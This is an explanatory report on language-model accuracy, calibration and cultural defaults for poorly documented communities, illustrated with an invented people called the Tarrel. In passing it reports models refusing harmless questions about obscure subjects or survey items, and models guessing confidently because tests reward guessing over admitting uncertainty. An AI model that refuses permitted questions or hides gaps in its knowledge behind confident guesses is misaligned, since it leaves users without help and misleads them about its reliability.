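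When Braslavski and colleagues checked claims against only the subject's own Wikipedia page, GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 for well-known subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 for obscure ones. Part of that gap may come from the checking, because a true claim about an obscure river counts as unsupported if the river's short page leaves it out. When they added other pages as evidence, the gap shrank by nearly half in each category, but mostly because scores for well-known subjects fell. Extra evidence shouldn't make a true claim less supported, so the checker probably got worse at finding the relevant passage.

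River lengths provide a test that doesn't rely on the checker. GPT-5's typical error, compared with the database Wikidata, was 51 kilometres for well-known rivers and 99 for obscure ones, even though obscure rivers are generally shorter. GPT-5 gave a length that could be compared with Wikidata's for only 420 obscure rivers, while a much smaller Qwen model did so for 507. GPT-5 seems to have handled some gaps in its knowledge by omitting the length.

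### What "no clear geographic bias" covers

Braslavski and colleagues also compared continents and found no clear geographic bias. On rivers, GPT-5 scored 0.55 for Africa, 0.62 for the Americas and 0.45 for Europe. On disasters, it scored higher for Africa than for any other region, at 0.78. If models simply did worse on anything outside the West, GPT-5 should not have scored lowest on European rivers.

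This result applies only to subjects already well documented in English. Of the 426,449 rivers listed in Wikidata, 40,914 had an English Wikipedia page, and 17,783 had a page that editors hadn't marked as a stub (too short or incomplete). Braslavski and colleagues used only these 17,783 because they needed text to check claims against. That was reasonable, but it excluded 96 per cent of rivers, including most of those for which a data gap is likely.

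The African sample was also tiny in two of the three categories, with 18 disasters and no cars, because the dataset's sources attributed only 88 disasters and four car models to Africa. The sample included only disasters with a full English article, which would have excluded the flooding of the Tarrel's valley. African floods with such articles may well have been unusually large or widely reported, so the 18 disasters may not be representative of the rest.

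Among subjects with a proper English article, continent seems to be a poor predictor of accuracy. Braslavski and colleagues suggest that differences between countries may matter more. Results for rivers and cars also may not apply to customs and communal history. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on holidays in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

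### A lower limit on false statements

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a "hallucination." In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, predicting text well causes a model to hallucinate sometimes, even when everything in its training text is true.

Their proof uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 30 of them are the only one of their species in the notebook, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is roughly 30 per cent. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a corpus indicates how much is missing from it.

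Here, a calibrated model is one that generates each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text. If 30 per cent of real statements about a district would be new to the model, about 30 per cent of the statements it generates must be new too. The model can't distinguish true new statements from false ones, and far more false ones are possible, so nearly all of that 30 per cent will be false.

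Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the limit holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen once ÷ n) − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that every fact is true, and that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. The facts must be arbitrary, so that no pattern lets the model infer one from the others. After training, all unseen statements must be equally likely to be true and, on average, equally likely to come up. The model generates text without a question to answer.

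Now take an invented district with 1,000 facts in the corpus, 300 of them seen once. The formula divides by the number of documents, counting repeats, so the model's minimum error rate is 30 per cent if "1,000 facts" means 1,000 documents, and lower if it means 1,000 different facts. The table assumes perfect calibration and so many possible falsehoods that the third term is negligible.

| What the corpus contains | n | Seen once ÷ n | 7 ÷ √n | Guaranteed minimum |
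|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 statements, 300 of them never repeated | 1,000 | 30% | 22% | 8% |
| 1,000 different facts, the other 700 seen twice each | 1,700 | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 different facts, the other 700 seen ten times each | 7,300 | 4.1% | 8.2% | None |
| 1,000,000 statements, 300,000 of them never repeated | 1,000,000 | 30% | 0.7% | 29.3% |

The limit is strong for a very large collection of facts but weak for a single district. When the guaranteed minimum is zero, the proof can't rule out an accurate model, but the model may still make errors. The proof also allows for a model that reproduces all 300 once-seen facts perfectly and invents others.

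The theorem may not apply to the fasting dates at all, because religious calendars often follow rules that a model could learn. It fits facts such as which family lived in which house before the flood. Even for those facts, its error rate describes what a model generates unprompted, which will mostly repeat common facts. Someone who asks only about obscure families could see far more errors.

Later work shows that the formula is a poor forecasting tool. Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the weights linking once-seen facts and miscalibration to hallucination varied considerably between models and datasets. *Innovation* (2026) points out that if some unseen facts are more likely to come up than others, Kalai and Vempala's weaker version guarantees nothing once the corpus grows past a certain size.

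*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". This version has a larger margin for chance. With 1,000 training examples, the margin exceeds 100 percentage points, so this version guarantees nothing about the district. With a million examples, the margin is still about 12 points.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Few people would mind that it was badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense.

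### Why training doesn't remove the guesses

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks the facts, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so declining never scores better than guessing. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing the Tarrel's fasting dates, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns nothing. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined score this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

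"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalising errors to match it. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining to answer scores zero. A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right then loses seven points on average, so the model does better to decline.

The argument rests on incentives and calculation, not on an experiment that trained models under both scoring rules. Other parts of post-training can have the opposite effect. Badhe and colleagues describe research in which such training made models decline harmless questions about obscure subjects or give generic answers. How a chatbot answers a question about the Tarrel depends on which tendency is stronger, and few developers would find out, because standard tests seldom include questions about such communities.

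### Signals of familiarity inside a model

Researchers can look inside a model for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a familiar name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The company's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that the model declines to answer by default. When a question mentions something familiar, certain features suppress that default and the model answers.

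The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the relevant fact is missing. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* (2025) notes that this could explain why a model declines questions about obscure people yet makes false statements about famous ones.

Ferrando and colleagues' *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified similar features in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. Strengthening these features could make the model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The tests were only in English. A later forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports that the mechanism also works in Arabic. The features responded to a familiar name whether or not the model's answer was right, including when it placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

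In October 2025, Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this distinction on two small open models in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They asked each model 12,293 factual questions, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. If this changed the model's prediction a lot, the answer had depended on associations with the name. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is giving a false answer based on a real association, since he lived there, while a model that places an unknown woman in Portland is merely picking a plausible city.

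The results for Llama 3 8B, one of the models, show how much this difference matters. The detection scores below come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| | Errors drawn from associations with the name | Errors with little connection to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,406 | 7,381 |
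| Best score for telling them from correct answers | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Share refused after training on examples of that type | 33% | 82% |
| Share of answers about the least popular subjects | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most popular subjects | 14% | 34% |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal signals mainly track whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether the result is true. Training the model to refuse errors of the second type also made it refuse 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The two models are much smaller than current commercial ones, and the questions were about single facts, so the exact figures may not apply to other models or types of question.

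The findings are fairly encouraging for the Tarrel. If the model has few associations with the name "Tarrel" and bases the fasting dates on what is typical of the religion, blocking the name would change little. The error would then be of the more detectable kind, and a developer could use the signal to trigger a warning or a search. The outlook may be worse for a people whose name is famous, perhaps from films and tourism, but who wrote little of the text about themselves. The model would have many associations with the name, and an answer built from them could look the same as recall in the model's internal activity. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on communities.

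### Calibration by language, region and community

Researchers have mainly compared languages to see whether models' confidence falls along with their accuracy where text is scarce. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarises older studies that found models' confidence matched their accuracy less closely outside English, especially in languages with little training text or a structure very unlike English.

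The most recent comparison is *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). It gave 25 open decision models the same questions in English and 13 other languages. These models choose from a list of options and give each one a probability.

| Language | Change in accuracy from English (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy above a threshold that gives 95% in English |
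|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

On average, confidence fell only half as far as accuracy. A clinic that accepted only answers above a confidence threshold chosen in English would see its error rate double in Tamil, from 5 to 10 per cent. On knowledge questions, accuracy in Tamil fell by 8.4 points more than confidence did. On reasoning tasks, the two fell by the same amount.

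The losses depend heavily on which model a developer starts from. The eight systems built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7, so scarce text alone doesn't determine the size of the loss. The averages may understate the losses, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English questions. In all 23 direct comparisons, the tested models did better on such translations than on human translations of the same questions.

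Post-training seems to cause some of the overconfidence. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports results from two tests, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. Training models to follow instructions in well-documented languages could greatly increase their confidence in poorly documented ones while barely improving their accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty, reduced this overconfidence without new examples in the poorly documented languages.

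*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that four older open models had gaps of 27 to 39 points between confidence and accuracy in poorly documented languages. Two of the models scored below 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing on the paper's four-option questions. They may often have failed to answer in the required format, which makes the size of the gaps hard to interpret.

Comparable figures by region or community are missing. Du and colleagues divide their results by language and task, and they tested only open models, so their findings don't show how well calibrated the leading commercial chatbots are about particular peoples. Results by language are a weak substitute because many of the questions were translated from English, and a model could answer them perfectly in Tamil without having learned much about Tamil villages. The nurse asks about the Tarrel in English,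 a language in which these tests would show no problem.

Measuring calibration for one community would take a lot of work. Du and colleagues needed about 200 checked answers in a language to reset the threshold so that it came close to its intended accuracy. For the Tarrel, somebody would have to write 200 questions whose answers the community agrees on and is willing to share.

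## Whose point of view the model takes as normal

Many questions about a community have no answer that all its members would accept. Suppose a 24-year-old Tarrel woman has a job offer in the capital, but her parents want her to stay, and the nurse asks a chatbot what to tell her. The chatbot suggests that the woman list her own goals, set some boundaries and explain her choice to her parents kindly. This advice assumes that the decision is hers and that her parents are an obstacle, though none of it is false. Many Tarrel might see the decision as the household's, with the woman having one voice in it.

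The nurse didn't ask for either view. She got the model's default viewpoint, which is the one its output takes when the prompt doesn't specify any.

### Where a default comes from

Part of the point of view a model takes as normal comes from its pretraining corpus. In 2026 *The Economist* gave survey questions to Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie rated God as extremely important and answered that it was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", according to extracts in the blog post *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026). Its developers presumably did not aim for these answers.

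According to the same extracts, Hannah Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and other models political questions in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured the government, compared with the answers in English. One would expect this if state media supply much of the text in some languages, as they do in Uyghur.

Models with little post-training also leaned toward particular points of view. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) finds that GPT-3 could overwrite or invert the values in a text even before OpenAI added extensive fine-tuning and safety layers.

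Post-training adds the points of view of the people who rate a model's responses and write its rules. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an Anthropic model pretrained mostly on English text. Its raters were mainly North Americans, whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Anthropic also trained it on a short list of written principles, some of which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

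How much each ingredient matters is unclear. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on ratings and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. But *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans.

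Developers' choices matter on some contested subjects. *The Economist* asked chatbots whether children should learn that gender identity can differ from biological sex. ChatGPT generally agreed, Grok rejected the idea, and Claude set out the arguments without taking a side. Their developers presumably train them on much of the same web text, so post-training probably explains a good deal of the difference.

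A developer's nationality is not always a reliable guide to its model's point of view. Chinese companies must follow content rules that cover political topics, but when Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, the model began its answer with "Yes" and listed documented abuses.

Researchers have also looked for signs that models process other languages through something like English. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features were active for all three, while separate features determined the language of the reply. English was the default output language. Sharing a concept across languages seems harmless for smallness but might not be for family, if the model learned that concept mostly from English text. The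 experiment didn't test concepts of that kind.

### Comparing models with national surveys

To find a model's default point of view, researchers usually give it a survey that people in many countries have already answered. The most popular is the World Values Survey, which has asked national samples about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The paper describes GPT's psychology as WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic).

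Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT matched a nation's people less closely as that distance grew. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation. The match correlated more strongly with national income and human development (0.85 for each), and about as strongly with the share of people online (0.69). Since these all tend to go together, the correlations can't show which of them produced the pattern.

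"Closest" is also relative. On two of the main dimensions in the survey data, GPT's answers were unlike those of any nation.

Atari and colleagues tested habits of thought as well as opinions. In one task, a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and chooses the two that belong together. Hair and beard share a category, while hair and shampoo are related by use. People in WEIRD societies pair words by category more often, and so did GPT, whose results were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

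Durmus and colleagues gave a language model 2,556 multiple-choice questions, most of them from the Pew Research Center's international polls. They compared the probability the model gave to each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

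The model's answers could still be far from American opinion on a particular question. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy. The model gave that option a probability of just over 1 per cent.

The third and most widely cited of these early studies, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), tested five GPT models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024. It used the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which cover matters such as the importance of God, trust in other people and respect for authority. The map places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" (emphasis on economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (emphasis on personal freedom and tolerance).

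Tao and colleagues told each model that it was "an average human being", or something similar, and averaged the results over ten wordings where they could. GPT-4o's answers placed it 0.20 units from Finland, which has less than 0.1% of the world's population, and 4.10 from Jordan.

They then repeated the test, telling the model that it was an average person born and living in a named country. The table shows GPT-4o's distance from that country's real position under each prompt.

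| Country | Prompted as "an average human being" | Prompted as a person from that country |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 countries and territories | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to national opinion in 71 per cent of cases. The match improved enormously for Jordan, but for Finland it had been nearly perfect when the country wasn't named and became much worse when it was. This suggests that the model wasn't simply retrieving accurate knowledge of each country.

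All five GPT models leaned towards self-expression, but their positions on the secular scale varied. GPT-3.5 was more secular than GPT-3. Tao and colleagues suggest that raters' cultural bias may have contributed, because OpenAI introduced training on ratings between the two. But OpenAI changed much else and published few details, so this is only a plausible guess.

### Do newer models still lean the same way?

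The models in those three studies are now old, but the general pattern has held up. *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models in 2026. Most were in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map, generally further into it than the countries there. Grok's answers emphasized personal freedom but were also unusually traditional.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' test on 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, several small open models, and models from China and the Arab world. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all leaned towards self-expression, and their average was only 0.39 units from Tao and colleagues' average for the GPT models.

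The nurse wanted advice, which is different from a survey answer. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, including arranged marriage, an eldest child living abroad and whether to challenge a manager. The prompts, in seven languages, represented users from ten countries. Two other models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (most collectivist) to 5 (most individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted from each reply's score a score based on survey answers from the user's country.

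On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey responses. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. It was largest for questions about marriage and women's careers, while advice about challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than the survey responses.

Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes in the training text, but a simpler possible explanation is that the models give similar advice to everyone. Japan has the most individualist survey score of the ten countries (4.07) and Nigeria the least (1.94). Identical advice for every country, scored at 3.75, would be 0.32 points too collectivist for Japan and 1.81 too individualist for Nigeria, close to what the audit found. The models did adapt somewhat to a named country, so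 this can't fully explain the result, but the Japanese figure alone is weak evidence of a stereotype.

The 0.76 is also a rough estimate, so the direction of the lean is more believable than its size. The figure depends on treating a survey answer about divorce, for instance, as the right score for advice about an arranged marriage. Scores from the two scoring models also correlated only moderately (0.58).

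National averages also hide a lot of variation within countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares ten commercial models with the European Social Survey and reports that the models' values matched some groups better than others, depending especially on education, income, occupation and religion. Together, the 15 personal characteristics it examined explained about as much of the variation between individuals as their country did.

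For the Tarrel, the national average could be misleading. A model that perfectly matched opinion in their country would mostly reflect the views of people who got electricity from the dam, because the four thousand Tarrel would hardly affect the figures.

### How far the scores depend on the question

The main objection to this research is that a model may not have stable opinions to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind survey comparisons: that a model's score doesn't depend on the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They found failures on all three.

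Nguyen and Ahmad measured the first problem by putting each of the ten questions to each model in 30 wordings, some neutral, some friendly and some combative. Where they could, they also repeated one wording with different random seeds. A change of tone alone moved one small model, Mistral 7B, by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o's default was from the average country in the study by Tao and colleagues. Another small model barely moved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fairly stable overall, but its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed in 25 of 29 rewordings.

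They then compared this noise with the differences between models. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 usable combinations of model and question (42 per cent). This is a good reason to distrust a ranking of models by culture, but it doesn't undermine the finding that models as a group lean one way, which Nguyen and Ahmad call robust. If every model gave almost the same Western answer to a question, the differences between them would be tiny, and even slight noise would exceed them.

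Nguyen and Ahmad question whether training text alone explains the models' lean toward the self-expressive side. Three Qwen models, which a Chinese company had trained on a lot of Chinese text, were still firmly on that side. AceGPT, which its developers had adapted for Arabic, refused to answer a question about national pride, so its position could not be calculated. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in a neutral answer as an illustration, the model was not near any Arab country. They conclude that the survey method may account for as much of the pattern as the training text does.

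That seems too strong, because they asked every question in English. A Chinese or Arabic model might answer differently in its main language, and adapting a model to Arabic doesn't necessarily undo what it learned in pretraining. But the refusals are a problem for this kind of test. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer questions about homosexuality or abortion in all 30 wordings, and those are among the questions that best distinguish cultures.

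Researchers disagree about how removing multiple-choice options affects models' answers. According to the review in *GYROval* (2026), one group found that models' choices became almost random once the group corrected for the order and labels of the options. Another found that cultural differences grew stronger when models could answer freely, and a third found similar results in both formats.

One reply to the critics is that people are inconsistent too. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites a study in which models' sensitivity to wording resembled known biases in human answers. This only partly answers the critics because, as *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues, a model's answer shouldn't change drastically when the meaning of the question stays the same, or it becomes hard to say what the answer represents.

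A better reply is to test models' decisions instead of their stated opinions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that rewording moderately affected how models described their values, but that their choices in concrete scenarios were highly stable. If that holds more widely, audits of models' advice are a better guide to what the nurse will be told than a position on a map is, though the audits are scored more crudely.

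### Asking in another language

A Tarrel patient might not avoid an English-speaking default by writing in her own language. The evidence that this works is mixed, even for major languages. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the answers remained closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion. The same thing happened in Chinese and Turkish. However, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists a later study, using Arabic and English, in which models matched a culture better when the questions were in its main language.

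In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the effect of switching from English to the user's language depended on the model. When the country was already named, the switch made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, and made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgements varied with the language, but not in a way that preserved the real differences between countries. So if a model answers differently in Hindi, its answer isn't necessarily closer to what people in India think.

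### Groups as outsiders describe them

Asking a model for a named group's view causes other problems, which Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson studied in 2025. They had models answer as members of particular identity groups, then compared the answers with what members wrote about themselves and what outsiders wrote when imitating them.

They identified two faults. The first is misportrayal, in which a model's answers resemble an outsider's idea of the group more than its members' own accounts. The Tarrel are particularly at risk of this, since outsiders wrote nearly all the text that mentions them. The second is flattening, in which the answers vary much less than those of real members.

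Durmus and colleagues had already found an example that fits both descriptions. They asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and then how someone from Russia would answer. About 31 per cent of Russians said it was unacceptable and 42 per cent said it was acceptable. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74 per cent and "acceptable" a probability of 0.5 per cent. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

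*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) examined when flattening occurs. The study gave models short descriptions of real people from 12 countries, including each person's age, religion and general outlook, and had the models predict their answers to six survey questions. It used Tulu 3, an open assistant built on Meta's Llama 3.1, to compare the stages of post-training. In the last column, 1 means the predictions varied as much as people's real answers, and 0 means everyone from a country got the same prediction.

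| Method of prediction | Exactly right (%) | Spread (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B after pretraining only | 50.3 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after training on example answers | 51.2 | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 after training on preferences | 49.7 | 0.64 |
| The same model, trained further on survey answers | 57.9 | 0.50 |
| Always choosing the question's most common answer | 52.6 | 0 |

Training on example answers changed the spread of the model's answers from somewhat too wide to much too narrow and hardly improved accuracy. Further training on real survey answers did improve accuracy, but it narrowed the spread again, more in some countries than in others. The final model kept 70 to 87 per cent of the human spread in WEIRD countries and only 11 per cent in Nigeria. If Nigerians' answers typically differed from their average by two points on a scale, the model's would differ by about a fifth of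 a point. Making the model's choice of words more random barely helped.

Six questions are not many, and a smaller model in the same study showed little difference between WEIRD countries and others. But the table also shows that accuracy is a poor test of whether a model represents a group, because ignoring the descriptions and always giving the most popular answer was more accurate than three of the four models.

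*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 42 questions in the European Social Survey. Given a respondent's demographic background, two small open models almost entirely failed to predict how that person's attitudes differed from those of others in the same country.

Models can also understate differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models portrayed different countries very similarly, placing them all near the middle of most scales. If the nurse asked what the Tarrel think about young women moving to the capital, she would probably get a single opinion, perhaps a stereotype or a bland compromise, and would not learn that Tarrel families are arguing about it.

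### Local knowledge that appears only on request

A model can have the relevant knowledge and still give a poor default answer. Naming Jordan in the prompt brought GPT-4o's answers close to Jordanian opinion, so the information behind the better answers must already have been in its parameters, even though the model hadn't used it for "an average human being".

That information may be quite limited. A model's answers to ten questions, reduced to two coordinates, can match a country's average without much information about the country, and the answers about Russia show that naming a country can produce a caricature. Success with Jordan also doesn't imply success with the Tarrel, since a prompt can't retrieve information that was never in the corpus.

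In practice, a user has to know to ask for a different point of view. The nurse could add "answer from the point of view of a Tarrel family", but only if she had noticed that the first answer was written from a particular point of view.

### How a default ranks knowledge traditions

A default also affects which bodies of knowledge a chatbot uses to explain the world. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) examined this from South Africa, using 112 replies they collected from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-six were stories prompted by two openings and 12 names that suggested different racial, ethnic and gender groups. The other 16 answered questions about development, such as "How can African countries achieve development?"

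In the stories, characters with Black African names tended to live in poor areas, and their families had made sacrifices for them. In one, Mthokozisi Sithole whispers encouragement to himself in isiZulu before facing the day. Schalk, a character with an Afrikaner name, has a month-by-month plan for his first year of university. Women generally had feelings and relationships, while men had careers. The stories were sympathetic and often well written, which McKenna and Tshuma think makes the pattern harder to notice.

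The replies about development drew on measures such as GDP, life expectancy and literacy. All four chatbots began by acknowledging that terms like "underdeveloped" are contested, then used the standard framework anyway. None mentioned the historian Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. Only one of the 16 replies mentioned the economist Dambisa Moyo, a prominent critic of aid.

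McKenna and Tshuma call their study exploratory and its findings suggestive, which is about right. They interpreted the replies themselves and did not count how often each feature appeared. They generally collected one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot, and another attempt might have turned out differently. Many Black South Africans do live in townships, so a fair test would compare the stories with how people actually live. They also don't report how many Western economists the same replies named, and Rodney's absence is less telling if there were hardly any.

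These critics accept that chatbots can write about African thinkers when asked, but object that chatbots treat these thinkers as a topic rather than drawing on them for explanations. A chatbot can summarize Rodney's argument for a student who already knows his name, but a student who asks why some countries are poor may never learn that the argument exists.

The same issue arises in medicine, where the stakes are higher. Suppose Tarrel healers treat fever with a tea made from a local bark, and never give it to pregnant women. A chatbot could write that the tea lowers fever, that the Tarrel believe it does, or that it features in Tarrel folklore. The first version presents the remedy as fact, the second as opinion and the third as a curiosity. McKenna and Tshuma did not ask about medicine, so their results don't show which version is most common.

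Some people would want the chatbot to judge every remedy by the same scientific evidence. A reader with a fever may drink the tea, and a long tradition of use doesn't make it safe. Herbalists in several countries used *Aristolochia* plants for centuries, and these can cause kidney failure and cancer. The harm may appear years later, so patients and healers could not easily have connected it with the plant. On this view, a chatbot that described such a remedy in the tradition's own terms, out of respect for the people who use it, would fail them.

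Others think a chatbot should first describe a tradition as its practitioners understand it. McKenna and Tshuma draw on the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni's idea of "epistemic freedom", the right to theorise and develop methods from one's own position. There is also a practical argument, since a summary that says only "no scientific evidence" can leave out useful information. In the 1970s the Chinese chemist Tu Youyou was looking for a malaria drug in sweet wormwood. An ancient text that described soaking the plant in water, without boiling it, led her to suspect that heat was destroying the active ingredient.

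A chatbot that judges too early may also judge the wrong claim. For example, if it misreads "the house is heavy" as a folk theory of depression, it may conclude that the theory is mistaken.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is clear. If someone asks "What do Tarrel healers do for a fever?", the model should describe the practice, including the rule about pregnancy. A parent who asks "Will this tea bring down my daughter's fever?" needs evidence, and the model should say plainly if nobody has tested the tea. Tu Youyou's case supports both sides, since she got the idea from the old text and trials showed that the drug worked.

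The dispute is harder to settle for values, because no trial can show how much say a family should have in a daughter's career. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, compares models' survey answers with both the values of WEIRD countries and human rights principles. The second comparison matters because a model could become less Western by agreeing that women should have fewer rights. Human rights principles don't depend on what a country's majority believes, although critics of a Western default may object that these principles have Western origins too. Some members of any community, perhaps including the 24-year-old with the job offer, will also reject the view that a chatbot presents as the community's.

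Even someone who wants scientific evidence to decide every medical question should object if the chatbot applies that standard unevenly. Some hospital advice also rests on habit or weak studies. A useful test would pair remedies from hospital leaflets with remedies from healers that have equally good evidence, then count how often the chatbot writes that the first "helps" and the second "is believed to help."

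## Sorting a community's answers into categories

The clinic's survey had only 200 answers from Tarrel patients. Governments, aid agencies and researchers often collect thousands, and somebody has to sort them before anyone can report that, say, a third of families worry about safety. Social scientists call this coding, which means labelling passages of text with categories to count and compare them.

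Coders often work from a fixed codebook, which lists categories with definitions, examples and rules for awkward cases. The clinic's codebook might have this entry: "Low mood: sadness, hopelessness or lack of energy keeps the patient at home. Do not use for bereavement."

### What the codebook leaves to the coder

Even this short entry leaves the coder to decide what the patient's words mean, whether she is describing herself or her household, and which reason matters most if she gives several. If nothing in the codebook fits, the coder has to notice that and choose "other" over the nearest match. People make these decisions using what they know about the patients, while a model uses its stored knowledge, which may matter more than the people who wrote the codebook expect.

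Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether models follow the definitions they are given. They attached each definition in a codebook for news reports of American protests to the wrong label, so that "rally" might be defined as a march. Mistral 7B, a small model, followed the supplied definition 11 per cent of the time and chose the label that normally goes with the text 56 per cent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, ten times larger, followed the definition in about a quarter of cases in a smaller version of the test, and also mostly chose the normal label.

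The test is a bit unfair, since a sensible human assistant might also assume that the codebook contained a misprint. Real codebooks rarely redefine "rally" as a march, but they often narrow an everyday term, as the clinic's entry does by excluding bereavement from low mood. Mishra and colleagues did not test that kind of change, but their results are a reason to doubt that a high score means the model is using the definitions. Further training on human-coded examples made the models more accurate on the original codebook but also more likely to stick to the usual labels. Adding examples labelled according to the new definitions did help. A few correctly labelled Tarrel answers might therefore improve the coding more than a careful paragraph about mourning would.

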